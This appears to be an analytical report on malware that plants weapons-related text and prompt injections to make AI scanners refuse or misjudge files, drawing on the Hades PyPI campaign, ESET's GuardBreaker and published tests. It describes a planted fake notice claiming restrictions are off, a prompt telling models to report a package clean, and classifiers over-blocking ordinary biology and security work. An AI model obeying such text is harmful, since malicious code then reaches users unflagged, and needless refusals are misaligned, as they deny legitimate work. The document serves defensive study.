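# Should AI labs restrict the analysis of malware that may contain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information?

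## How AI models read malware, and why they refuse weapons questions

A security scanner has to read everything in a malicious file because the harmful part could be anywhere in it. Publicly available AI models must not help anyone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, so the companies that make them train them to refuse such requests. In 2026, malware authors began putting text about these weapons into their files, hoping that an AI model scanning the file would refuse to read further and leave the malicious code unexamined.

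AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text in reply. A security firm that rents a model sends the contents of a suspicious file to the lab's servers and gets an assessment back. Any limit the lab puts on the model therefore limits what the firm can have it read.

### What an analyst does with a malicious file

Malware is software written to harm the people whose machines it runs on. It may steal passwords, lock files for ransom or let an intruder in. The payload is the part that does the damage, and much of the rest delivers and hides it. Hiding it usually involves obfuscation, which means rewriting code or data so that a person can't make sense of it but a computer can still use it. Deobfuscation turns it back into something readable.

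Malware can be hidden under several layers, as a poisoned package from June 2026 shows. StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects software build systems, analyzed a compromised release of ensmallen, a machine-learning package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. An attacker had added one obfuscated line that ran whenever a programmer loaded the package. That line downloaded a legitimate tool for running JavaScript and used it to start a second file, which held sixteen payloads, each compressed and encrypted under its own key. Reading that file in a text editor would have revealed very little about the payloads, so StepSecurity had to decrypt them to learn that some read secrets from a machine's memory and others installed back doors.

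Analysts can find out what such a file does by reading its code without running it (static analysis) or by running it on a sealed-off machine and watching (dynamic analysis). An analyst at the German antivirus company G DATA (2026) let AI models use both methods, with a separate virtual machine for each. The machine for reading code has an internet connection because its AI tools need one. The machine for running malware is a Windows system connected only to the first machine, through an internal link.

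Planted weapons text, meaning words about CBRN weapons that a malware author puts in a file to make an AI model refuse it, works only against a model that reads the text. It is typically placed in a comment, a note in the code that the computer skips. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes an analysis of one such file, which opens with the comment and has the real malware right after it. Dynamic analysis is unaffected because the comment never runs. Many static methods also still work, and the quoted analysis lists pattern-matching rules, measures of how random the data looks and ordinary deobfuscation among them. A system is vulnerable if it gives the top of the file to a language model before doing anything else.

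### From file to verdict

Code Insight is a system of roughly that type, though a careful one. It belongs to VirusTotal, a Google service where people upload suspicious files to be scanned by more than 70 antivirus engines. VirusTotal started it in 2023 on small scripts and has since extended it to compiled programs, which are much harder to read because they don't include the human-readable source code. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes how it handles programs for Apple devices.

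VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day. Fully translating each program back into something like source code would often produce too much text for any model and take too long at that volume, so VirusTotal's Code Insight system extracts the informative parts: the points where the program starts, the outside functions it calls, summaries of selected functions, and the strings (readable text) inside it. The system sends all of this to Google's Gemini model in a single request, and Gemini returns a summary of what the program does and a judgement on whether it is malicious. A person reads the result, or another program acts on it. VirusTotal (2026) is experimenting with having AI agents (models that take actions by themselves) use Code Insight while they decide, so that nobody has to check afterwards.

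This is triage, the first sorting of files into harmless, suspicious and malicious. The reason for giving it to a model is mainly the number of files. Quintero and colleagues say that a person read fewer than 1% of new files in depth. On one day in October 2025 they ran 9,981 new Apple programs through Code Insight with no other information. It flagged 164 as malicious, while the antivirus engines together flagged 67. Many of the extra files were adware, licence crackers and similar grey software, and at least one was a harmless component of a programmer's tool that Code Insight described correctly but misjudged. VirusTotal (2023) had warned at the launch that the model would make errors of judgement. But experts who analysed the files by hand found that two that no engine had caught did steal data and passwords.

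Scanners that watch package registries work in a similar way, with less text. *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) describes one that Joe Desimone built in an afternoon at the security company Elastic. It watches PyPI and npm (the equivalent registry for JavaScript) for new releases of the 15,000 most popular packages. It downloads the old and new versions without installing either, compares them, and uses a model to judge whether the changes are malicious. If the model judges that they are, the scanner sends an alert to a chat channel. Three days after he built it, the scanner caught an attack on Axios, a JavaScript library that many programs depend on. The model is prompted to give a verdict of either malicious or benign, and a refusal would provide neither.

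Larger systems add a second check. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog, describes a system in which a cheap model screens every change and a stronger one investigates whatever the first flags as suspicious. On 690 test changes, the second stage reduced false positives (harmless changes marked as malicious) from 17 to none. If the cheap model marks a change as benign, the process ends, and the company's cost estimates assume that 95 packages in 100 stop there. People check the packages that the system marks as malicious. Because the second stage can correct a false alarm but not a miss, the system depends heavily on what the first model does when it meets text it tends to avoid.

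### Why a model turns weapons questions away

CBRN safeguards are meant to prevent uplift, which is the help a model gives a person towards a harmful end beyond what that person could get without it. How much uplift current models give is disputed, but the labs consider the size of the possible harm as much as its likelihood. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had set the biology safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model cautiously because misuse could be catastrophic. A lab that reasons this way will accept a fair number of false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

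The labs use two mechanisms, which behave differently when a malicious file comes along.

One way to make a model refuse weapons questions is to train it to. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says that the company trains Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. The model itself reads the request and writes a reply declining it. Training doesn't always work, because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the model answers what it should refuse.

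The other mechanism, which Anthropic added for that reason, is the safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything in a forbidden category. In Anthropic's newer design, a check that uses very little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking that family of safeguards, and none found a single method that reliably drew detailed answers to every CBRN question in the test. Because the testers were trying to extract weapons information, the result doesn't measure how the classifier treats a security firm whose file happens to mention weapons.

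When a classifier screens requests, the main model may never see the file. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that a prompt that triggered Fable 5's classifiers did not reach Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered instead as a fallback. Programs that called Fable 5 directly got no answer unless their developers had set up a fallback. According to an Anthropic support page, a classifier can stop a request before the answer begins or cut it off partway through.

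A malware scanner that uses an AI model may have to detect two forms of refusal. In the first, the request is blocked, and Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* warns that this returns a normal response, not an error. According to Anthropic's technical description, the response includes a refusal marker and the name of the policy area that caused the refusal, and the example response has no content. A scanner can check for the marker if its developer has programmed it to. In the second, the model writes the refusal itself as ordinary prose in place of a verdict, and the scanner has to recognise it from the text.

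The policy area in Anthropic's example is cybersecurity. According to the same newsletter article, Fable 5's classifiers screened for questions about cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. A malware analyst can therefore get a refusal because of the malicious code itself, even if the file contains no weapons text. Loosening the CBRN safeguards would not prevent that refusal.

### Prompt injection

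A model asked to analyse a file receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, as text. Ryan Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026), written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, explains that a model that doesn't strictly separate the question from the file's contents may follow a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which a user types the overriding command into a chat, from indirect injection, in which an attacker leaves it in a web page, an email or source code that a model will later read. Malware authors use indirect injection.

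Much of the text that attackers have planted in malware is simply meant to persuade AI models, falsely, that the code is harmless. Cloudflare, which hosts small programs for its customers, found a script containing thousands of lines, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. Fetterman describes an earlier case in which a two-line comment presented a program for controlling other people's computers as a harmless arithmetic exercise.

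Planted weapons text can work without any such belief. The antivirus company ESET found a script, used by a Russia-aligned group against a target in Ukraine, with a comment that asked for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET's *GuardBreaker* calls this a very simple attempt at prompt injection. That description fits a model trained to refuse, which mistakes the attacker's question for its user's and declines to answer. It fits a classifier less well, because a classifier that reacts to the subject of a text may be triggered without mistaking anything for an instruction. Fetterman recommends building scanners so that text inside a file always counts as evidence and never as instruction. That should help a model that confuses the two, but whether it helps with a classifier depends on whether the classifier takes into account where the text came from.

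### Two things a file might contain

"Malware that may contain CBRN information" can mean two quite different files, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The file ESET found is an example of planted weapons text. It contains a question about nuclear weapons but no answer. The attacker wanted models to refuse to read the script. If a model reads all of it and reports that it downloads further malware and has a decoy comment about weapons near the code, that report contains no information about how weapons work. Reading the file therefore poses almost no safety risk.

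The other possibility is embedded CBRN content, meaning real technical information about CBRN materials, weapons or plants inside a malicious file. A program that steals documents might contain files taken from a weapons laboratory. A program meant to sabotage a chemical plant would probably need details of that plant's equipment. Somebody might also wrap a sensitive document in malicious-looking code and ask a model to "analyse" it. ESET's survey of tricks against AI scanners includes no case of this kind. The closest is its suggestion that attackers could pass off malicious code as confidential data, which is the reverse. But malicious files do carry data in odd places. For example, Desimone tuned his scanner on a package whose payload was hidden inside audio files.

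Analysis can itself do harm when malware contains chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. Most people who hold encrypted or scrambled material can't use it, and a capable model that decodes, tidies and explains it may give them something they could not have got on their own. The risk therefore depends on who is asking and how much of the result the model prints. The model can label a file "malicious" without revealing its contents, but a complete deobfuscated copy might reveal everything in it.

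Nobody can tell which sort of file it is without reading some of it, and an automated safeguard that goes by subject matter may treat both sorts alike. It may also stop files of neither sort if they contain ordinary biology, as bioinformatics packages do. SC Media reported in June 2026 that the security firm Socket had found 37 malicious PyPI releases aimed at bioinformatics software.

Labs and their critics could take any of three positions. A lab could have its model refuse every file that contains weapons material, leaving the security team to examine the file by other means. It could let the model analyse these files without restriction, reasoning that defenders need to know everything a hostile file contains. Or it could limit the analysis, either by having the model analyse the code but withhold the weapons content, or by giving the full analysis only to people whose identity and work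 the lab has checked.

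## Weapons text planted in malware, and how often it works

When models refuse to analyze suspicious files, the harm to defenders depends partly on how often attackers try to cause refusals and how often they succeed. Attackers have been planting messages for AI scanners in malware since at least January 2025. The early messages claimed that the code was harmless. Weapons text came later, and only two cases have had much public attention: a campaign against Python programmers in June 2026, and a script used against a target in Ukraine, which ESET made public that August. Researchers have also run a few tests of planted text in general, and the results vary widely between models.

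### The first messages to AI scanners

The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 written in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. It opens a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The author named the variables after fruit to make the code harder to follow. The two-line comment at the top, mentioned earlier, presents the script as a harmless arithmetic exercise, but Fetterman points out that the script contains no code for one. Google's threat intelligence group has reported the use of FRUITSHELL in real attacks.

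Other attackers copied the comment. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL's first upload to VirusTotal, Talos found the same words in nine more scripts from at least four separate actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, and they ranged from simple to quite advanced. The wording may have begun as teaching material. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos traced one text of this kind to a named red team instructor, someone who teaches people to test an organisation's defences by attacking it with permission. The text turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. The article doesn't identify the text, but the description fits FRUITSHELL's comment.

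Attackers who copied the comment evidently thought it was worth two lines. Their copying is little evidence that it worked, since the comment takes almost no effort to add, doesn't interfere with the program, and attackers usually don't learn how a scanner reacted to it. Fetterman infers that people who plant such text believe AI models are reading their files. That seems right for most of them, though some may have had other reasons. In June 2025 Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, described a malware prototype whose instructions to AI models failed against some of them. The researchers could only speculate about the author's motive, and suggested practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement.

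While all of these messages are meant to make the model give a wrong answer, planted weapons text is meant to stop it from answering at all by triggering a safeguard that the model's maker built in.

### The Hades packages

Hades is the name of a wave of attacks on PyPI in June 2026, part of a longer campaign known as Miasma. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Socket, a company that checks open-source packages for malicious code, found 37 malicious releases of 19 packages in the first wave. Each release included a small file that Python runs automatically whenever it starts, so the malicious code could run even if the programmer who installed the package never used it. That file downloaded Bun, a legitimate tool for running JavaScript, and used it to run a heavily obfuscated script.

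OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, reports that the script stole settings files, the keys programmers use to log in to other machines, and passwords for cloud services from people who had installed one of the packages. The script sent these to a GitHub repository that the attackers controlled. The entry attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP.

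A second wave followed on 8 June. The attackers published releases on PyPI that had no counterpart in the projects' public source code on GitHub, according to the security company Endor Labs and SecurityWeek. StepSecurity counted at least 29 affected packages. In some packages, the loader (the part that starts the malware) no longer came with the payload and searched the victim's Python folders for it instead, so a scanner checking one package might see only half of the attack. k-reel's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, a repost of Socket's report, describes attackers quickly changing their delivery methods and package themes.

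Endor Labs analyzed a release of ensmallen in which the attackers had left the readable Python code unmodified and hidden the trigger in a compiled component, where nobody reading the source would see it. The component ran a JavaScript file of about 5.4 megabytes. The first 99 lines were a comment that the attackers had written to look like an official document. In it, they claimed that the model's usual restrictions were off and demanded help with biological and nuclear weapons. The entire executable payload was on line 101.

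The demand is meant to provoke a refusal, as Tom's Hardware explained, and the false claim about restrictions probably serves the same purpose. The claim looks like a crude jailbreak, which gives a model that recognises it another reason to decline. If the jailbreak did succeed, which is unlikely, the model would write about weapons instead of reporting on the code.

The sources infer the text's purpose from the file, but they differ in how firmly they state it. Socket's researchers, as quoted by SC Media, said that the attackers were likely trying to trigger a refusal. The OSV entry for gpsea, a related package that also contains the text, states this aim without qualification. The inference is a good one because the comment sits directly in front of the payload, and its false instructions make sense only if a language model reads them. A human analyst who opened the file would see at once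 that something was badly wrong, so the attackers can't have written the comment to reassure people.

Socket's researchers thought the trick had limited reach. Their analysis, which Schneier quotes, lists methods that still work despite it. Nobody in these accounts claims that Hades spread further because of the comment.

StepSecurity found a different kind of text in the same broader campaign. According to ESET, it was a prompt instructing any model that read the file to disregard the malicious code and report the package as clean. This is a blunter version of the older FRUITSHELL approach, and changing CBRN safeguards would not affect it. So the Hades attackers, or people working alongside them, were trying to make models refuse the analysis in some places and give a false verdict in others. They may not have known which would work better.

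The size of the campaign is weak evidence of how common weapons text is. SecurityWeek reports 471 malicious artifacts across npm and PyPI, but that total includes files in which nobody has reported weapons text. Published analyses document the text in specific files, such as those from ensmallen and gpsea. Many of the packages may have carried copies of the same script, in which case one attacker's decision to add a comment would be counted dozens of times.

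### Did the attackers choose biology packages as cover?

Many of the Hades packages were tools for bioinformatics, the use of software to study biological data. SC Media lists six genuine packages as infected: embiggen, ensmallen, gpsea, phenopacket-store-toolkit, ppkt2synergy and pyphetools. Several of these deal with genetic conditions and patients' symptoms. Because such code is full of words about genes and diseases, an attacker might reason that a refusal to read it would look like an ordinary false positive. Somebody would probably investigate if a scanner refused to read a website-building library because of biological weapons, but if it refused to read a genetics package, a busy reviewer might assume that the safeguard had overreacted to normal biology and approve the package.

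No public evidence shows that the attackers thought this way, and there may be a simpler explanation. The malware stole credentials, and the attackers may have used stolen credentials to publish the poisoned releases. If so, the packages they poisoned were those whose maintainers happened to have their credentials stolen. The cluster of packages in one field could then arise because the maintainers of one research tool also maintain others, or work with people who do.

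The targets also included packages outside bioinformatics. The first wave included general programming utilities such as cmd2func and executor-http. The second included packages for machine learning on graphs and packages named after MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. SC Media also lists new packages whose names are slight misspellings of popular ones, which catch programmers who make typos. Text about biology would look out of place in any of these. The comment also contains a request about nuclear weapons, which would look out of place even in a genetics tool.

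Daily Security Review's *Shai-Hulud Hades Wave Poisons 29 Bioinformatics PyPI Packages* interprets the shift towards researchers as an extension of what the campaign was already doing. Earlier waves targeted software developers, who constantly install packages and keep valuable passwords on their machines. Scientists who write code do the same. This explanation doesn't depend on any theory about AI safeguards, and it accounts for the packages unrelated to biology.

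The overlap could matter even if it was accidental. A security team that scans bioinformatics software will see more false positives than most, and people who see many false positives tend to stop checking them. That is a reason to expect planted weapons text to work more often in these packages than elsewhere, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

### GuardBreaker

The second case involves a much more serious attacker, a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099. ESET made the group's script with the nuclear-weapon request public at the end of August 2026, and named the technique GuardBreaker. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI* (2026) reports that UAC-0099 breaks into organisations and hands the useful ones over to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence. UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy organisations.

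The script is in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language, and belongs to an early stage of the attack. It downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a loader that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, had described the chain of infection in a July advisory, including MATCHBOIL's second version and two other programs, LUNCHPOKE and BURNYBEAR. ESET drew attention to the comment, which is far shorter than the one in Hades. It contains only the request, with no false official document and no claim that restrictions are off.

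ESET interprets the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 thought its target's defences might include an AI system. The group's other recent attacks support this, because their malware checked whether the machine was running IDA or Wireshark. Analysts use these programs to take malware apart and to watch network traffic, respectively, so finding one running suggests that an analyst is watching. A group that already checks for human analysts would plausibly add one line aimed at an AI one. The comment doesn't show that the Ukrainian target used an AI scanner, or that the group knew what the target used.

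The two cases also differ in how much a single refusal would help the attacker. The Hades attackers published dozens of releases on a public registry that several security companies watch. If one company's scanner refused to read them, another company could still catch one, and then everybody could search for the same file. To stay hidden, the attack would need the text to work on nearly all of the scanners. UAC-0099 was sending its script to a particular target. There may have been only one scanner between the script and that target, so one refusal might have been enough. A technique that fails most of the time can therefore still be useful to a group like this.

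Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Help Net Security that attackers will manipulate AI-assisted analysis if nothing else backs it up. He added that some of the older methods are cheaper and more reliable than using a complex model for every problem. ESET sells products that combine many such methods, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Socket reached a similar one about Hades.

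### How often planted text works

A good test of planted weapons text would give several models the same real malicious files with and without the text, repeat each trial many times, and count correct verdicts, false verdicts of "harmless" and refusals separately. The tests from Talos, Cloudflare and an independent researcher each do part of this.

Talos has the largest collection of real samples. In *Introducing CAIRN*, Fetterman (2026) describes the toolkit he and his colleagues use to find them. CAIRN searches what other systems have already recorded about a file, such as its readable text, its behaviour in a sealed-off test machine and the labels antivirus engines gave it. It never downloads or runs the file itself. It has up to 24 search filters. Some look for the web addresses of AI companies, which suggest that the malware itself uses a model, and one looks for text addressed to AI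 analysis systems. A set of rules then sorts the results into three levels: files with some trace of AI in them, files whose traces together suggest a real use of AI, and confirmed, named families of malware.

With this method Talos identified 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis. They belong to the families FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. VirusTotal receives more than two million files every day, so 84 in 19 months is very few. The true number is surely higher, because Talos counted only confirmed families and CAIRN finds only what its filters match. The filter for this kind of text matches words addressed explicitly to AI systems, so it might miss a comment like GuardBreaker's, which contains a question about a weapon but never mentions an AI.

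Talos also tested the techniques, and Fetterman reports that in the best cases they steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. He describes the approach as easy to add but inconsistent in its effect. He also notes that the text always has to be in plain, readable form. A malware author can encrypt the payload but not the message, because the model has to read it, so other tools can find the message too.

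The 35% figure applies only to the best techniques, and it counts any outcome that suited the attacker: a false verdict of "harmless", a refusal, or an answer that never got as far as the malicious code. These outcomes have different causes. If most of them were false verdicts, the figure would be evidence that text in a file can mislead some models, which is a real problem but unrelated to CBRN safeguards. A lab deciding how to treat malware that mentions weapons needs to know what share of runs ended in a refusal because of the weapons text. The 35% figure is neither that share nor an upper limit on it, since a technique that rarely misleads models might often make them refuse.

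The success rate of planted text also has to be compared with how often the same files would get past the model without it. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a test that measured this. After finding the script with thousands of lines of reassurance for AI reviewers, Cloudflare's researchers collected 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing and a third for disguising internet traffic. They made 23 versions of each, with different amounts of reassuring text in five languages, and put them to seven AI models in 18,400 requests. The report doesn't name the models, but three were flagship systems and four were cheaper and faster. On average, the models caught only about 67% of the original scripts. Since they missed about a third with no text added, an attacker whose script got through might well have credited the comment when the script would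 have passed without it.

The planted text had mixed effects. In a first, smaller round on short extracts, it mostly backfired, because the models treated loud claims of innocence as a sign of malicious code. In the larger round, one of the cheaper models did clearly worse with some amounts of added text, while another did better. The flagship models mostly held steady or became more likely to flag the files. Cloudflare concluded that, for most flagship models, such text does more to identify malicious code than to get it past the scanner, although it found conditions in which detection fell across the models as a group. Features of the files unrelated to the messages made a bigger difference than the messages did.

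The text in Cloudflare's experiment claimed that the code was harmless, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of weapons text. Even so, some flagship models occasionally returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. A scanner therefore needs a way to handle a missing verdict even if no attacker plants weapons text again. Cloudflare used models hosted on its own systems, and it warns that many providers process requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the customer. Safety classifiers do this kind of processing, so a test without them could miss most of the refusals that weapons text would cause at a lab that uses them.

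### Weapons text and Claude Opus 4.6

The most direct evidence on weapons text comes from *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), and it suggests that the text may have no effect. The paper is mainly about whether misleading variable names survive when a model deobfuscates code, but Guzmán Lorenzo also tested other things an author might put in a program to disrupt an AI reading it. He took a harmless JavaScript program that simulates forces between connected points and added inert text to it: wrong comments, legal threats, CBRN-related strings, and combinations of these. He then gave the versions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a tool in which the model can open files and run commands. In all seven tests, the model recognised the added text as dead code or prompt injection and continued the analysis.

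This is encouraging for defenders. The model noticed the odd text, identified it and continued, as a human analyst would. This fits Cloudflare's finding that strong models often treat planted text as a clue.

Seven tests can't settle much, though. Guzmán Lorenzo ran each one once, and only some of them contained anything about CBRN weapons. If planted text worked 20% of the time, seven failures in a row would still happen about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). At 35%, the figure from Talos, they would happen about one time in twenty. The result is therefore evidence against a very high success rate on this model, but the true rate could still be high enough to satisfy an attacker.

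Another of his results shows how unreliable a single run can be. In the first, exploratory round, decoy functions that looked like malware had no effect on the model in one test file. In the second round, he sent requests to the model directly, without Claude Code's tools, and repeated each condition several times. A version with similar decoys then produced a refusal in all five runs. The change of interface may explain the difference, or the first result may have been a fluke. He didn't repeat the tests of CBRN strings in the second round, so we don't know whether those results would have held up. The paper also lists file 03 both among those with no effect and among those that caused refusals, which makes the count of seven a little less certain.

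The host program was harmless as well. A model can easily decide how to treat a stray remark about weapons in a physics simulation, because nothing else in the file is suspicious. In Hades and GuardBreaker, the text comes with real malicious code, which might itself make the model refuse. Guzmán Lorenzo found some support for this. When he added readable functions with malware-like logic to the program, Opus 4.6 refused in all three runs, and so did Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. If a model already refuses to read a file, adding weapons text gains the attacker nothing, and a test that didn't check for this might wrongly attribute the refusal to the text.

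The wording of the request seems to matter too. With one harmless file, the model never refused a plain request to deobfuscate it, but Guzmán Lorenzo counted a refusal in all five runs when he framed the request as a security question. If that result is right, it's a problem for security companies, because all the requests their malware scanners send are security questions.

However, he counted refusals with a program that searched the answers for words and phrases such as "malware", "compromised" and "I won't". It would count "this file is malware, do not run it" as a refusal, although that is a correct verdict for a scanner. An answer to a security question is also more likely to contain the word "malware" whatever it concludes. He checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the program on all of them, which helps, but ten is a small share of 192. In one exploratory test the model declared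 an entire file to be malware and declined to read further, so the refusal would not have helped the attacker.

The findings also cover only one model, Opus 4.6, at one time. Guzmán Lorenzo designed, ran and scored the tests alone in March and April 2026, and he acknowledges these limits. Claude Fable 5, which came out later, has classifiers that can stop a request before the main model sees it. If they block a file, the main model has no chance to show good judgement about the planted text, as Opus 4.6 did.

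### What nobody has shown

No public report so far names a commercial scanner defeated by planted weapons text. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), a post on a small security blog, says the evidence on GuardBreaker indicates that its creators intended to interfere with AI analysis, but doesn't prove that it bypassed any particular model or product. The same is true of Hades. We know that the attackers wrote the text and where they put it, but not whether any scanner stopped reading because of it.

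This lack of reports is weaker evidence than it may seem, because every known sample is one that somebody caught. If planted text had worked perfectly on a scanner, the file would have gone through, and the company running the scanner might not know. A company that did find out would have good commercial reasons to fix the problem quietly. However, researchers found Hades and GuardBreaker despite the text, which fits Socket's view that it threatens only systems that depend on a model's first reading. We can't tell from their success whether an AI scanner had earlier stopped analyzing the same files.

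Companies that run models over large numbers of files could answer much of this from their own records. They could count how many files led to a refusal, how many of those turned out to be malicious, and how many contained text about weapons. The labs could make similar counts of blocked requests, at least where a security company has told them what it uses the model for. These counts would miss malicious files that nobody identified, but they would give a refusal rate for real malware on deployed systems with the classifiers switched on.

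## How a safeguard's refusal becomes a missed detection

When a model refuses to read a malicious file, the file gets past the scanner only if the scanner treats the missing answer as a clean result. The AI lab is responsible for the refusal, but how the scanner handles it is up to the scanner's developer. Suppose a scanner uses a lab's model to check a malicious Python package that has text about weapons above the payload. Several things can stop the analysis before the scanner gets a verdict, and what the scanner receives instead can depend on which one occurred.

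### Extracting the text

The scanner first converts the file to text and fits it into a request. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can handle only a limited number at once. The Hades script in ensmallen was about 5.4 megabytes, which is well over a million tokens at the usual rough rate of four characters each. Even the long-context version of Claude Fable 5 takes only a million, so the scanner has to leave something out. A simple scanner might send only the beginning, where the weapons comment is.

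Cutting the file badly can cause a miss even when the model doesn't refuse. In Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception*, models detected only 12–18% of files larger than three megabytes, whatever comments they contained. Cloudflare attributes this to large bundled libraries, which use up the model's context window, and to the difficulty of picking out a few malicious lines from so much harmless code even when everything fits. The analysis that Schneier quotes lists the related risk that a model given the top of a file first may classify the file before reaching the malware. In these cases the scanner receives an ordinary verdict, with no sign that the model missed the malware.

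### The input check

A safety classifier at the lab may check the request before the main model answers it. Anthropic has published two papers on how it builds these classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper, describes how Anthropic trains a classifier from a written list of what to allow and what to block, which it calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the allowed entries include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, and the blocked entries include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes example requests and answers for the entries. Anthropic paraphrases and translates these examples and wraps some of them in jailbreaks, so that the classifier has to learn the subject and not just the wording. It then trains a language model on the labelled examples and a stock of harmless text to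 score how likely a text is to be harmful. The system blocks anything that scores above a set threshold.

The allowed side of the list does much to keep false positives down. If it omits a kind of request, such as a malware scan of a file with a weapons question in it, the classifier has to go by the most similar examples it has seen, and some of those may lead it to block the request wrongly. Anthropic trained the 2025 input classifier to block requests that try to set up coded communication, and a request to decode a scrambled file that also mentions weapons could resemble one.

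The first version blocked far too much, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic had accepted this to make the system withstand attack. It then expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and trained new classifiers. An improved CBRN version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. A version covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

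The 2026 design has a cheaper first stage. As the main model works through a conversation, it produces large sets of numbers (activations) that represent what it is processing. A linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of those numbers, gives each exchange a running score at almost no cost. If the score is high, the system calls in a separate classifier and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

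An oversensitive probe is acceptable because a high score leads only to a closer look. Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, without affecting users. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all requests.

That very low figure is an average over all users, most of whom never mention biology or weapons, so a security company can't use it to estimate how many of its files the system would block. In the 2025 paper, false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and in the 2026 paper, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic also tuned its thresholds on ordinary chatbot conversations. None of the test sets in these papers consists of malicious files, let alone files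 written to set the classifier off.

### The safety margin

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that it expects to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the reasoning for cybersecurity. Classifiers make mistakes, so a threshold set exactly where harmful requests begin would let some harmful ones through. Anthropic sets the threshold well before that point, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. This margin also limits jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets a request slightly past the threshold usually reaches only harmless material.

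For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It went further in June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards and the US government briefly put the model under export controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

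The margin makes sense against people who want an answer that the lab doesn't want to give. But somebody who plants weapons text in malware wants a block, and a wider margin lets them trigger one with less alarming text. Widening the margin to resist the first kind of attacker therefore makes the classifier easier for the second kind to exploit. I expect any lab that does so to see more planted text, at least if scanners handle refusals badly.

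### Fable 5's biology checks

Fable 5 shows how much a wide margin can block. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has safety classifiers that Mythos 5 lacks. The two share an underlying model, so Fable 5's blocks come from a separate layer that Anthropic can adjust without retraining it.

Anthropic tells users in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and web search results, and that content they didn't type can cause a block. A comment in a malicious file could therefore cause one.

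When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. The company said in August that it had known this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

An independent test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of what users encountered. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model tested in the same way, answered all 120.

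| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions in the test, including one about natural selection in giraffes. If it blocked such questions less than 80% of the time, 15 blocks out of 15 would have been unlikely (0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.04), so it probably blocks most ordinary biology. The test's headline result, that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, is much less certain. It blocked four fewer of the 15 virology questions, and a gap that small could be chance.

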